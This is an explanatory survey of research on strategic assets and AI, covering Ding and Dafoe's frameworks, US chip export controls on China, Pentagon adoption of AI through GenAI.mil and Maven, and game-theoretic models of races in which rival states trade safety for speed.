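The same habit of mind made it easy to overlook rayon, a textile fiber in production since the nineteenth century. Manufacturers of missiles and space rockets used a special kind in their nozzles, and by 1988 only one plant, in Virginia, was making it. When the owner closed the plant that year, the government had to arrange emergency funding to reopen it. This rayon was hardly high-tech, but it fits the dependency logic because it was essential and had only one supplier and no ready substitute.

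The other false negative was military software, an example of the infrastructure logic. By the 1980s nearly every new weapon depended on software, and better methods of writing it would have helped all the armed services. But no single service or weapons program would have received the whole benefit, so each had too little reason to pay for better methods.

Ding and Dafoe offered the case to illustrate how the framework could help. They acknowledged that it does not prove that the United States would have made better choices with the framework, or that better choices would have changed the outcome of the rivalry. The case also relies on hindsight, since it is easy to see that rayon was strategic once the only plant has closed. A stronger test would have analysts score a long list of goods before knowing which ones would cause trouble, and compare their results with those of officials using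 the old rules of thumb.

### What kind of asset is AI?

Ding and Dafoe found all three logics in AI but ranked the infrastructure logic first. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, spreads to many uses and depends on complementary inventions. Most of its benefits would come from changes in many industries, and AI developers would capture only some of those benefits. If so, governments should worry less about owning the best system and more about whether the rest of the economy can use AI well.

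Ding and Dafoe thought the cumulative logic applied to AI less strongly than people commonly assumed, because the barriers to entry were fairly low. In 2021 researchers still published most of their methods, so newcomers could learn quickly from the leaders. The dependency logic applied mainly to computing hardware, because China relied on foreign companies for advanced chips and the machines that make them.

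This led to a trade-off over chip-making equipment. The United States could exploit China's dependency by refusing to sell it the machines. But American equipment makers use the income from sales to China to pay for research that keeps them ahead, and their lead is itself a cumulative asset. A ban could therefore weaken the lead that made China dependent, and it would also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own machines or buy them from another country.

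### The chip controls

The article came out before the United States tried this policy on a large scale. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and expanded the rules in 2023 and 2024, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025). CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, listed four far-reaching updates from December 2024 and January 2025, the last weeks of the Biden administration. They added 140 companies to a list of restricted buyers, extended the controls to an advanced type of computer memory, and set rules for the spread of AI chips around the world.

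The vocabulary was still imprecise. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes a speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called export controls themselves "a new strategic asset".

Ding and Dafoe were at least partly right about the trade-off. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the equipment controls were encouraging China to develop its own machines and buy more from other countries, which ultimately hurt American technological leadership. But the controls cannot be the only cause. China issued "Made in China 2025" in May 2015, more than seven years before the October 2022 controls, so it would have tried to make more of its own technology anyway.

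One way to reduce the problem is to get other suppliers to cooperate. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security argued in 2023 that this was vital to any strategy for controlling chips, and she returned to the argument after reports of Chinese progress (Kilcrease 2025, in *Choking on Export Controls?*). In December 2025 the United States and several partners founded the Pax Silica alliance to protect the chip industry. Its members include Japan and the Netherlands, the other two leading producers of chip-making equipment, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. If the members keep cooperating, China will have fewer foreign machines to choose from, but they cannot stop it from building its own.

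American policy had become less consistent by then. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a license for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In May it announced that it would withdraw Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips (KubeDojo's *The Chip War*), and that summer it decided to let H20 sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger this decision caused among national security experts and the counterargument that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to develop its own.

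Both sides of that dispute can appeal to the dependency logic, one to justify using the dependency now and the other to justify preserving it by continuing to sell. The framework explains why the choice is hard but does not settle it, because the answer depends on how fast China can replace the chips, which no factor in the formula measures.

China seems to have decided not to remain dependent on American chips. The United States relaxed its chip restrictions early in 2026, but by mid-May no Nvidia chips had arrived in China, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*. One reason was that the Chinese government now favored domestic producers such as Huawei. China also has its own choke point in rare earths, metals that many advanced products require. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argued that the American chip controls would outlast China's leverage over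 rare earths. Both countries have been learning where they depend on each other, and both have reason to change that before the next crisis.

### Does infrastructure still come first?

The ranking of the three logics is harder to judge. On one reading, events have supported Ding and Dafoe's doubts about the cumulative logic. *The Great AI Game*, published in July 2026 by the Austrian research institute oiip, described a consistent pattern of freely available models catching up with the leading ones within months. In that respect AI does not seem much like aircraft engines, which rivals cannot match so quickly.

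But the same paper found that one or two companies control each of several layers of the AI supply chain, so AI is more vulnerable to a cutoff than oil, which countries can buy from many places. Training a leading model also takes far more computing power than it did in 2021. Hardware is now a higher barrier to entry than ideas, which makes both the cumulative and dependency logics stronger than they looked when the article came out.

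Time matters even more, because benefits that spread through a whole economy arrive slowly, and a country can concentrate on them if it has decades. By Ding and Dafoe's rough dates, electricity was strategic for about thirty years and railroads for about forty. The International Center for Law & Economics made the related point that the value of chip controls depends on whether transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives in two or three years or in a decade or more. Briefly delaying a rival could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives soon, but a decade gives the rival time to build its own chips.

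Fast progress could also change the ranking. If AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing, and the cumulative logic would then rank first. Ding and Dafoe's ranking is best read as applying to a technology that develops like electricity. Many members of the AI safety community expect AI to develop much faster, and so question that comparison.

US policy has not clearly followed the ranking in either period. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), published by the EU's security research institute (EUISS), described the restrictions from 2017 to mid-2025 as mainly an attempt to keep China from leading in AI and other new technologies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to speed up construction of AI infrastructure, but data centers are not what Ding and Dafoe meant by the infrastructure logic. A country could have more data centers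 than any other while its hospitals, factories and schools make little use of AI.

### Later uses and rival frameworks

Connor Wright of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized the article in July 2021 under the same title, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, and accepted both its formula and its ranking. Wright had expected AI to rank as more strategic and attributed the result to AI's low barriers to entry, which Wright thought people often overlooked.

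Russell and McGravey's *Digital oil* (2025), in *International Affairs*, also compared AI to oil, arguing that oil is a better analogy for chips and AI than nuclear technology is. In both industries, private companies dominate, supply chains are vulnerable, and states compete. The article drew policy recommendations from the history of oil, including international bodies to oversee the trade in raw materials for chips. Its abstract mentions neither Ding and Dafoe nor externalities. The two articles are compatible, but they use oil differently. Ding and Dafoe treat it as one of many assets to which their test applies, so a policy that worked for oil would suit AI only where the same logic applied. This is a useful check on the analogy because AI models, unlike oil, are not used up when someone uses them.

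Aggarwal and Reddie (2025), in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, developed a rival account with five factors: market conditions, domestic politics, the nature of the technology, international rules and the wider balance of power. They do not cite Ding and Dafoe, although both pairs draw on some of the same earlier research. The main difference is that Aggarwal and Reddie wanted to explain when governments do intervene in markets, while Ding and Dafoe wanted to say when they should. Domestic politics therefore features heavily in the first account and hardly at all in the second.

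A government can correctly identify a strategic asset and still adopt a poor policy, as a case from the same journal issue shows. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three materials for making chips. South Korea had a real dependency, and by Ding and Dafoe's test its government was right to pay attention. But Min Gyo Koo argued that the subsidies that followed were driven by ideology, lacked clear measures of success, and kept failing "zombie" companies alive.

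Policy institutes have continued to write their own tests. In *Critical Conditions*, Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) complained that officials now call so many goods critical that the word has lost its meaning. Ding and Dafoe had made a similar point five years earlier. The method in *Critical Conditions* has four steps: map where a good comes from, look for direct dependence on hostile states, look for indirect dependence, and estimate how well the market could adapt. The paper deliberately leaves out footnotes and theory, so it doesn't show whether its writers knew the *Security Studies* article.

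Their method covers the dependency logic in much more detail than Ding and Dafoe did, and it accounts for how the target of a cutoff will respond, which Ding and Dafoe left out. When China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies and agencies built new supply chains and found substitutes within several years. Bromley and his co-authors also warned that companies seeking subsidies exaggerate how critical their products are. This is a problem for any test that relies on judgment, including Ding and Dafoe's, which has three unmeasured factors. However, a method built around dependence would probably have missed military software in the 1980s, because no foreign country was threatening to cut it off.

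The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* proposes a shorter test based on exposure, strategic importance and feasibility. Feasibility means whether a country can realistically do anything about the problem. Ding and Dafoe had little need to consider this because they were writing about great powers, but a smaller country may need to assess it first.

The European Policy Centre's *The critical in critical technologies* argues that the question is now how countries manage foreign ownership and control of the systems they rely on, rather than which technologies are critical. But no government can examine every foreign owner of every system with equal care, so officials would still need some way to choose which ones to examine most closely.

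The infrastructure logic is probably the idea that has spread most widely, though in a new form. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that economic competition between great powers depends most on how widely a country spreads a new technology through its economy. NYU DRI's *Beyond the Frontier* uses this later work to criticize the American rush to build the most advanced AI before China does.

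## General-purpose military transformation in the European Journal of International Security

Ding and Dafoe had compared AI to electricity in *Security Studies*, but few scholars had studied how electricity affected armies and navies, so readers could learn little about war from the comparison. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied that history and found that electricity changed military power slowly, through many small improvements and partly through its use in factories. It most helped countries with strong electrical industries. If AI follows the same timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

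The article went online in February 2023, twenty months after the working paper, Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021).

### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

Scholars of military innovation mostly study particular weapons, such as nuclear bombs or aircraft carriers. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz had already written that AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. But he analyzed it by adapting a theory he had built for single military innovations, while Ding and Dafoe started from economics.

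Economists identify a general-purpose technology by its continual improvement, many uses and dependence on complementary inventions. The technology keeps improving because a field of research grows up around it. The complementary inventions take time to develop. For example, factories had to wait for better machine tools before they could give each machine its own electric motor.

Aircraft engines have two of these marks. They have kept improving and they work closely with other technologies, but their range of uses is narrow. Computers have all three. Armed forces use them to process data for targeting, supply, codebreaking and many other tasks, and had to reorganize to use them well. As an informal test, Ding and Dafoe also noted that people talk about the computerization of the military but have no such word for aircraft engines.

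The marks of a general-purpose technology measure its breadth rather than its importance. Nuclear fission changed world politics, but it fails the test because nearly all its military value lies in one kind of weapon. The test is much easier to apply in hindsight, since it takes decades to see how long a technology will keep improving and how far it will spread. Ding and Dafoe nevertheless counted AI as general-purpose, and expressed doubt only about whether its impact would be as large as electricity's.

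### The theory

Ding and Dafoe called the effect of such a technology on military power a general-purpose military transformation (GMT). The technology leads to many innovations across all branches of the armed forces, so its effect is broad and hard to foresee.

It is partly indirect because the technology also makes industry more productive, and productive industries can supply more and better weapons. Here Ding and Dafoe relied on Michael Beckley, who had studied hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to have more effective militaries.

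The effect is also delayed, because people have to learn new skills, reorganize their work and invent complementary technologies. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, though they did eventually show up there.

According to the theory, armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry gain most, because they can adopt the whole range of applications while others manage only a few. A civilian economy has many more uses for a general-purpose technology than an army does, so companies drive its development. Armed forces then have to hire from the civilian workforce and accept commercial standards.

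Other scholars had expected nearly the opposite. In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) argued that general-purpose technologies do more to level the balance of power than "prestige" technologies such as space programs, which cost more to start and depend more on governments. Horowitz had similarly argued that commercially developed AI would spread quickly, so the military gap between the United States and China could narrow.

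The dispute is largely about what counts as adoption. Ding and Dafoe wrote that an army that buys one dynamo, or electric generator, has not meaningfully adopted electricity. A weaker army might be able to copy a program for recognizing tanks in photographs within months, but using AI well in supply, maintenance, intelligence and training together is much harder.

Horowitz's views overlap with Ding and Dafoe's. He had warned that the cost of computing might limit the best AI to the richest countries, as they acknowledged in a footnote. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the future of warfare*, he later described general-purpose technologies as affecting national power both directly and through the economy, much as they had. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose military transformation preserves the existing order only if the countries with strong militaries also have strong civilian industries.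 Under their theory, a challenger with a weaker army but a better civilian AI sector should gain ground, so we can't tell whether AI favors the United States or China without measuring both countries' civilian AI sectors.

### How electricity changed war

Ding and Dafoe mainly covered the period from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They used engineering journals, the writings of officers who introduced electrical equipment, and the records of a wartime tribunal that heard appeals against conscription.

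Many people at the time expected electrical superweapons. In 1911 an American magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance and make guns obsolete. Armed forces instead got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio. Dreadnought battleships could fire heavy guns accurately at long range because electrical instruments and communications let officers direct all the guns from one place. Militaries also began to target each other's radio signals. Russian forces jammed Japanese battleships' signals in 1904, and in the First World War the British tracked German submarines by their transmissions.

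The evidence for the indirect effect is thinner. Electric motors made mass production possible, and in the Second World War American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had a huge population and plenty of oil, and its factories were not bombed. The article does not separate electricity's contribution from these advantages.

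To show the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced radio and the electrical operation of guns through different branches of the armed forces:

| Innovation | First in service | First used in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
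| Electrically powered miniguns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s |

The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea.

These dates are less convincing when compared with those for the submarine, Ding and Dafoe's example of a narrow technology with a short delay. The US Navy introduced what most historians count as the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. Radio took about as long to spread, from British warships in 1900 to a "patchy global network" in 1914. It looks slower only if the count begins in 1888, when Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but inventors had also been building submarines long before 1900. Electricity as a whole is better evidence of a long delay. The dynamo dates from 1866, radar became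 important only in the 1940s, and Ding and Dafoe placed the end of the electrical transformation in the Second World War.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Armies depended on civilian electricians even in countries with strong industries. Shortly before the First World War, American companies paid electricians about $100 a month, while the US Army paid a sergeant with similar skills about $40. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts until 1898, while commercial companies were moving to alternating current. It eventually adopted the commercial standard because running a separate system became too expensive.

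Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry explained which militaries gained most. Russia was a first-rank power before the war and seemed to be getting stronger, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Its army suffered for this at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans took 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. One history that Ding and Dafoe cite attributes the defeat largely to poor communications.

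The Russian military had paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidized companies, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

Russia was poorer than Britain and may have been worse at adopting any new technology. The submarine comparison is meant to rule this out as the explanation. Submarines appeared in the same period and also changed war at sea, but they had few civilian uses, and Russian shipbuilding was weak too. If general backwardness were the cause, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines.

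Ding and Dafoe concluded that Russia's problem with electricity was specific to a technology that needs skilled people throughout the economy, because Russia did not have the same problem with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 in total.

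The comparison has a flaw that they mentioned only in a footnote. Submarines were partly electrical, and one of the main shortcomings of the Russian boats was that Russia depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines. This supports the view that a weak electrical industry hurt Russia, but it also makes the submarine an imperfect example of a technology that doesn't need a strong one. A submarine fleet also needs far fewer specialists than a communications network for a whole army, so perhaps Russia was just better at small projects. If so, it would also have fallen behind in a large project with only one use, and the difference would have nothing to do with general-purpose technologies.

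Ding and Dafoe acknowledged the limits of a single case and called the article a building block. Their American evidence suggests that the theory is incomplete, since the US Navy was slow to adopt radio despite the country's strong electrical industry. Civilian strength may be necessary but not sufficient, with the rest depending on whether officers will accept the change, which is closer to Horowitz's emphasis on organization. The natural next test would be to study steam engines and computers, each in more countries.

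### The 2050s estimate

Ding and Dafoe thought people paid too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expected AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and in making factories more efficient. They also thought a country would gain more from many ordinary AI engineers than from a few star researchers, because general models need adapting to many specific military jobs.

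Ding and Dafoe argued that AI would take far longer to transform military power than the ten to twenty years expected in several influential articles. They dated the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, when researchers made breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Electrification in the United States did not take off until the 1920s, which they counted as four decades after the major inventions. The same delay would put AI's takeoff in the early 2050s.

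The estimated date is only as reliable as the comparison with electricity, and a footnote mentions evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did. The date also depends on where the count begins and ends. More than seventy years passed between the dynamo of 1866 and the Second World War, which would put the equivalent point for AI in the 2080s. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how long the process could take.

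Ding and Dafoe added that electricity is a guide to AI only if military competition today resembles that of the late nineteenth century. A difference in competition could greatly change how long the transformation takes. According to *Technological change and the international system*, which covers two hundred years, countries have adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, because they feared falling behind their rivals.

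### Progress and adoption in 2025 and 2026

Ding and Dafoe warned against confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by armed forces. General-purpose technologies usually improve quickly, but armed forces don't usually adopt them quickly. The 2050s estimate can therefore be tested only against adoption, not against the sudden improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws in 2026.

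In April 2025, Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that it was "still very early days" for widespread use of AI in economies or militaries, and that a lag of several decades was normal.

The Pentagon has moved quickly since then. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. About 80,000 of them were using commercial AI tools that month, and 1.5 million were by June 2026, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*. In September an official put the total at 1.7 million out of 3 million, including about half a million who used AI almost every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure the same week, so the counts are inconsistent.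 Even the lowest count shows remarkably fast uptake compared with the 15 years the US Navy took with radio.

But having an account on GenAI.mil may be like owning a dynamo. The Pentagon often cites the drafting of reports to Congress, which one official said had dropped from 200 hours of staff time to five. Rogelberg noted that nobody had yet shown whether the work was any good.

Maven is stronger evidence. In 2018 Horowitz described it as a program to analyze drone video automatically. The current Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January, and helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data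 systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2050s estimate, because AI had changed how a leading military fights within about 15 years of the deep learning breakthroughs. But the change came in intelligence and decision support, where Ding and Dafoe expected it.

It is less clear whether AI made the military more effective. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but news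 reports blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI.

Ding and Dafoe defined military effectiveness as how well armed forces turn resources into fighting power. By that definition, striking thousands of targets quickly may count as an improvement even if it doesn't win the war. The war therefore gives some support to people who expected early effects, but it does not show that AI has changed the balance of power between states.

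Adoption has been much slower away from the battlefield. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains and logistics for a long war. The indirect effect through industry has hardly begun. Rogelberg cited a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5 percent of American businesses were using AI in May 2026, and also cited analysts who found modest productivity gains or none.

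The Pentagon's dependence on civilian industry also fits the theory. The department has largely given up the generative AI models its own laboratories built, much as the army once gave up direct current, and its staff can now use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. US government agencies have trouble getting AI experts to judge companies' proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and the army had a similar problem in 1910.

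The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers, so it has asked Congress to pay for its own. If secure computing becomes the main constraint, a strong civilian industry will not be enough, and countries that can't afford separate data centers will fall further behind.

All of this evidence comes from the United States, and it shows that a country with a leading military and a leading AI industry can adopt some uses of AI quickly. Researchers would need comparable figures from China and weaker states to learn whether AI preserves or narrows the gaps between militaries.

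### Short timelines

Many people in the AI safety community expect AI to surpass human experts within years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so capable that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project shortened its timelines again later that year.

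Both forecasts could be right, because a capability could arrive in 2028 and have its main military effects in the 2050s. But many people with short timelines also expect the consequences to follow quickly, and they have a serious argument against the comparison with electricity. Electrification was slow partly because engineers were scarce and people had to redesign factories around the new motors. An AI that can replace engineers could do much of the work needed to adopt it. Armed forces would still have to build hardware, test weapons and persuade officers to trust them, which might take years, but perhaps not decades. Ding and Dafoe listed autonomy as a difference between AI and electricity but did not work out how it would affect the delay.

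When the article appeared, Dafoe was head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind and still president of GovAI, so the slow estimate came partly from someone at a leading AI laboratory. The estimate doesn't show when Dafoe personally expected transformative AI, because it depended on assuming that AI would follow electricity's timetable.

A slow transformation could still be dangerous. While at Yale, Dafoe argued on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that extreme risks could emerge even if AI methods stopped improving. For example, with more data, sensors and computing power, existing AI might reveal the positions of most submarines that carry nuclear missiles. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that new technology only makes changes possible, and that military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. If that is right, rivalry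 could push armed forces to adopt AI sooner than they adopted electricity, and before they know how to use it well.

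## Races for dangerous technology in the Journal of Conflict Resolution

Rivalry can push a state to use a new technology before making it safe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled this danger mathematically in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that a race is usually safer when rivals know each other's capabilities, but that this knowledge can make the race more dangerous when even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

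Nicholas Emery-Xu was in the economics department at UCLA, and Andrew Park worked at Uber. Open Philanthropy and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university program on threats to human survival, funded the work. The article therefore has closer financial ties to the AI safety community than Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on the offense-defense balance, which received European public funding.

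### The 2013 model

The article builds on a much simpler model from the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, and assumed that this AI would be extremely powerful and might cause a disaster. The institute released the paper as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

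Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them. A team therefore doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and sees a rival's success as equal to a disaster if enmity is 1.

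Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
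|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls as µ rises because capability then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which becomes rare as µ rises. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, even if both are strong. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

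Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. An early draft of the later article was titled *Information Hazards in AI Races*. But the hazard depends on enmity. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when both teams know both capabilities.

More teams usually made the race more dangerous. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raised the risk from 0 to 60 percent, even if no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They thought secrecy might help where enmity was high, but warned that it could make agreements harder to reach.

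*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the model to support the assumption that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) lists it among its references.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this was unrealistic because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes a discovery first. They kept most of the older model but let chance affect which team wins.

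Two states compete to build a powerful military technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is:

k = x − s

A state with a capability of 0.9 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 has a performance of 0.4. A rival with a capability of 0.6 can match that performance by cutting its safety level to 0.2.

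The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. As before, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus enmity. Each state therefore wants to win, but also wants the winner to be careful.

The chance of winning comes from a contest success function, the same kind of tool that Garfinkel and Dafoe used for attack and defense. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the logistic version:

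P(state 1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Only the difference between the two performances matters, so the formula can also be written with the lead alone:

P(leader wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and decisiveness is 1, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.82), or about 55 percent. With the same lead and a decisiveness of 20, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.018), or about 98 percent. If decisiveness is infinite, the leader always wins and the results match those of the 2013 model.

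Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one and everyone can see how to build it.

### Why decisive races are more dangerous

A state that slightly lowers its safety level becomes more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning rises only a little when luck decides most of the outcome. It rises much more in decisive races, where a slight lead is enough to win, so states lower safety further in those races.

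When two equally capable states know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1, the formula implies that each chooses a safety level of 2 ÷ m, where m is decisiveness, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. The risk of disaster is therefore 50 percent at a decisiveness of 4 and 90 percent at 20. Each state still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had chosen complete safety.

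Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states do not know their rival's capability, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When states do know it, they proved only that risk is higher in extremely decisive races than in extremely indecisive ones. In their simulations of this second case, risk rose sharply and then fell slightly once decisiveness passed 20.

### What rivals know about each other

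The article covers the same three conditions as the 2013 model. In one, states do not know their own capabilities. This case is mainly a benchmark, since governments usually have some idea of what they can build. In the private case, each state knows only its own capability, as in a race between secret programs. In the public case, both states know both capabilities, either because they have demonstrated them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953, or because spying has made secrecy impossible.

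Publicity can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, the laggard has little to gain from taking risks and the leader can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both take more risks. For example, in a perfectly decisive race with an enmity of 0.9, a leader whose capability is 0.09 higher than its rival's chooses a safety level of only 0.1. With a lead of 0.45 it chooses 0.5, and with a lead of 0.9 or more it takes no risk.

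In the article's main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 77 percent chance of winning.

The ranking changes because how strongly states respond to luck depends on what they know about their rivals. Close rivals who know they are close have the most to gain from cutting corners in a very decisive race. As luck matters more, that gain shrinks quickly and both become much more careful. In the private case, the winner and loser are usually further apart, so a little more luck hardly changes the odds and states have less reason to adjust.

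However, the advantage of secrecy in very decisive races may be small. For the capabilities and enmity in the main example, the 2013 formulas give a risk just under 50 percent for both public and private information when the better performer always wins. If capabilities range up to 2 instead, the risks are 38 percent with public information and 30 percent with private. So a government deciding whether to reveal its progress would need some idea of how much capabilities vary, as well as how decisive the race is.

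Emery-Xu and colleagues also proved that the risk of disaster is never higher when states do not know their own capabilities than when they do. A state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners will help. The result is interesting but not useful as policy, since no government will choose to remain ignorant of its own weapons program.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

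In the basic model, only the winner's safety level matters. But the loser may run dangerous tests too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled overall safety as a weighted average of the two sides' levels. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases toward half.

One reason is that each state now gets less of the benefit of its own caution. It still gives up performance to be safer, but the result depends partly on its rival. Economists call this a public-good problem, because everyone benefits from safety and each side would prefer that the other make the sacrifice. The loser is also usually the weaker state, which has probably given up more safety.

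In a perfectly decisive race where states do not know any capabilities, the values from the main example give a disaster risk of 20 percent if only the winner's safety level matters and 56 percent if both states' safety levels count equally.

Higher enmity also leads to more corner-cutting. Enmity may be high because the states are old rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be very harmful. Even bitter rivals have less reason to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet.

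Emery-Xu and colleagues then assumed that democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. In the model, a democracy takes more risks when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's carelessness. The evidence for the assumption is weak because it comes from research on military casualties, and a government that protects its soldiers may still be careless in its laboratories.

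In general, states in the model are more careful when a disaster would harm them more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a later, bleaker model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In it, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second removes so much of the value of waiting. If that is right, warning governments about the scale of the danger may do little by itself.

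### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues used the Manhattan Project to show how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The project's spending eventually reached 0.4 percent of US GDP.

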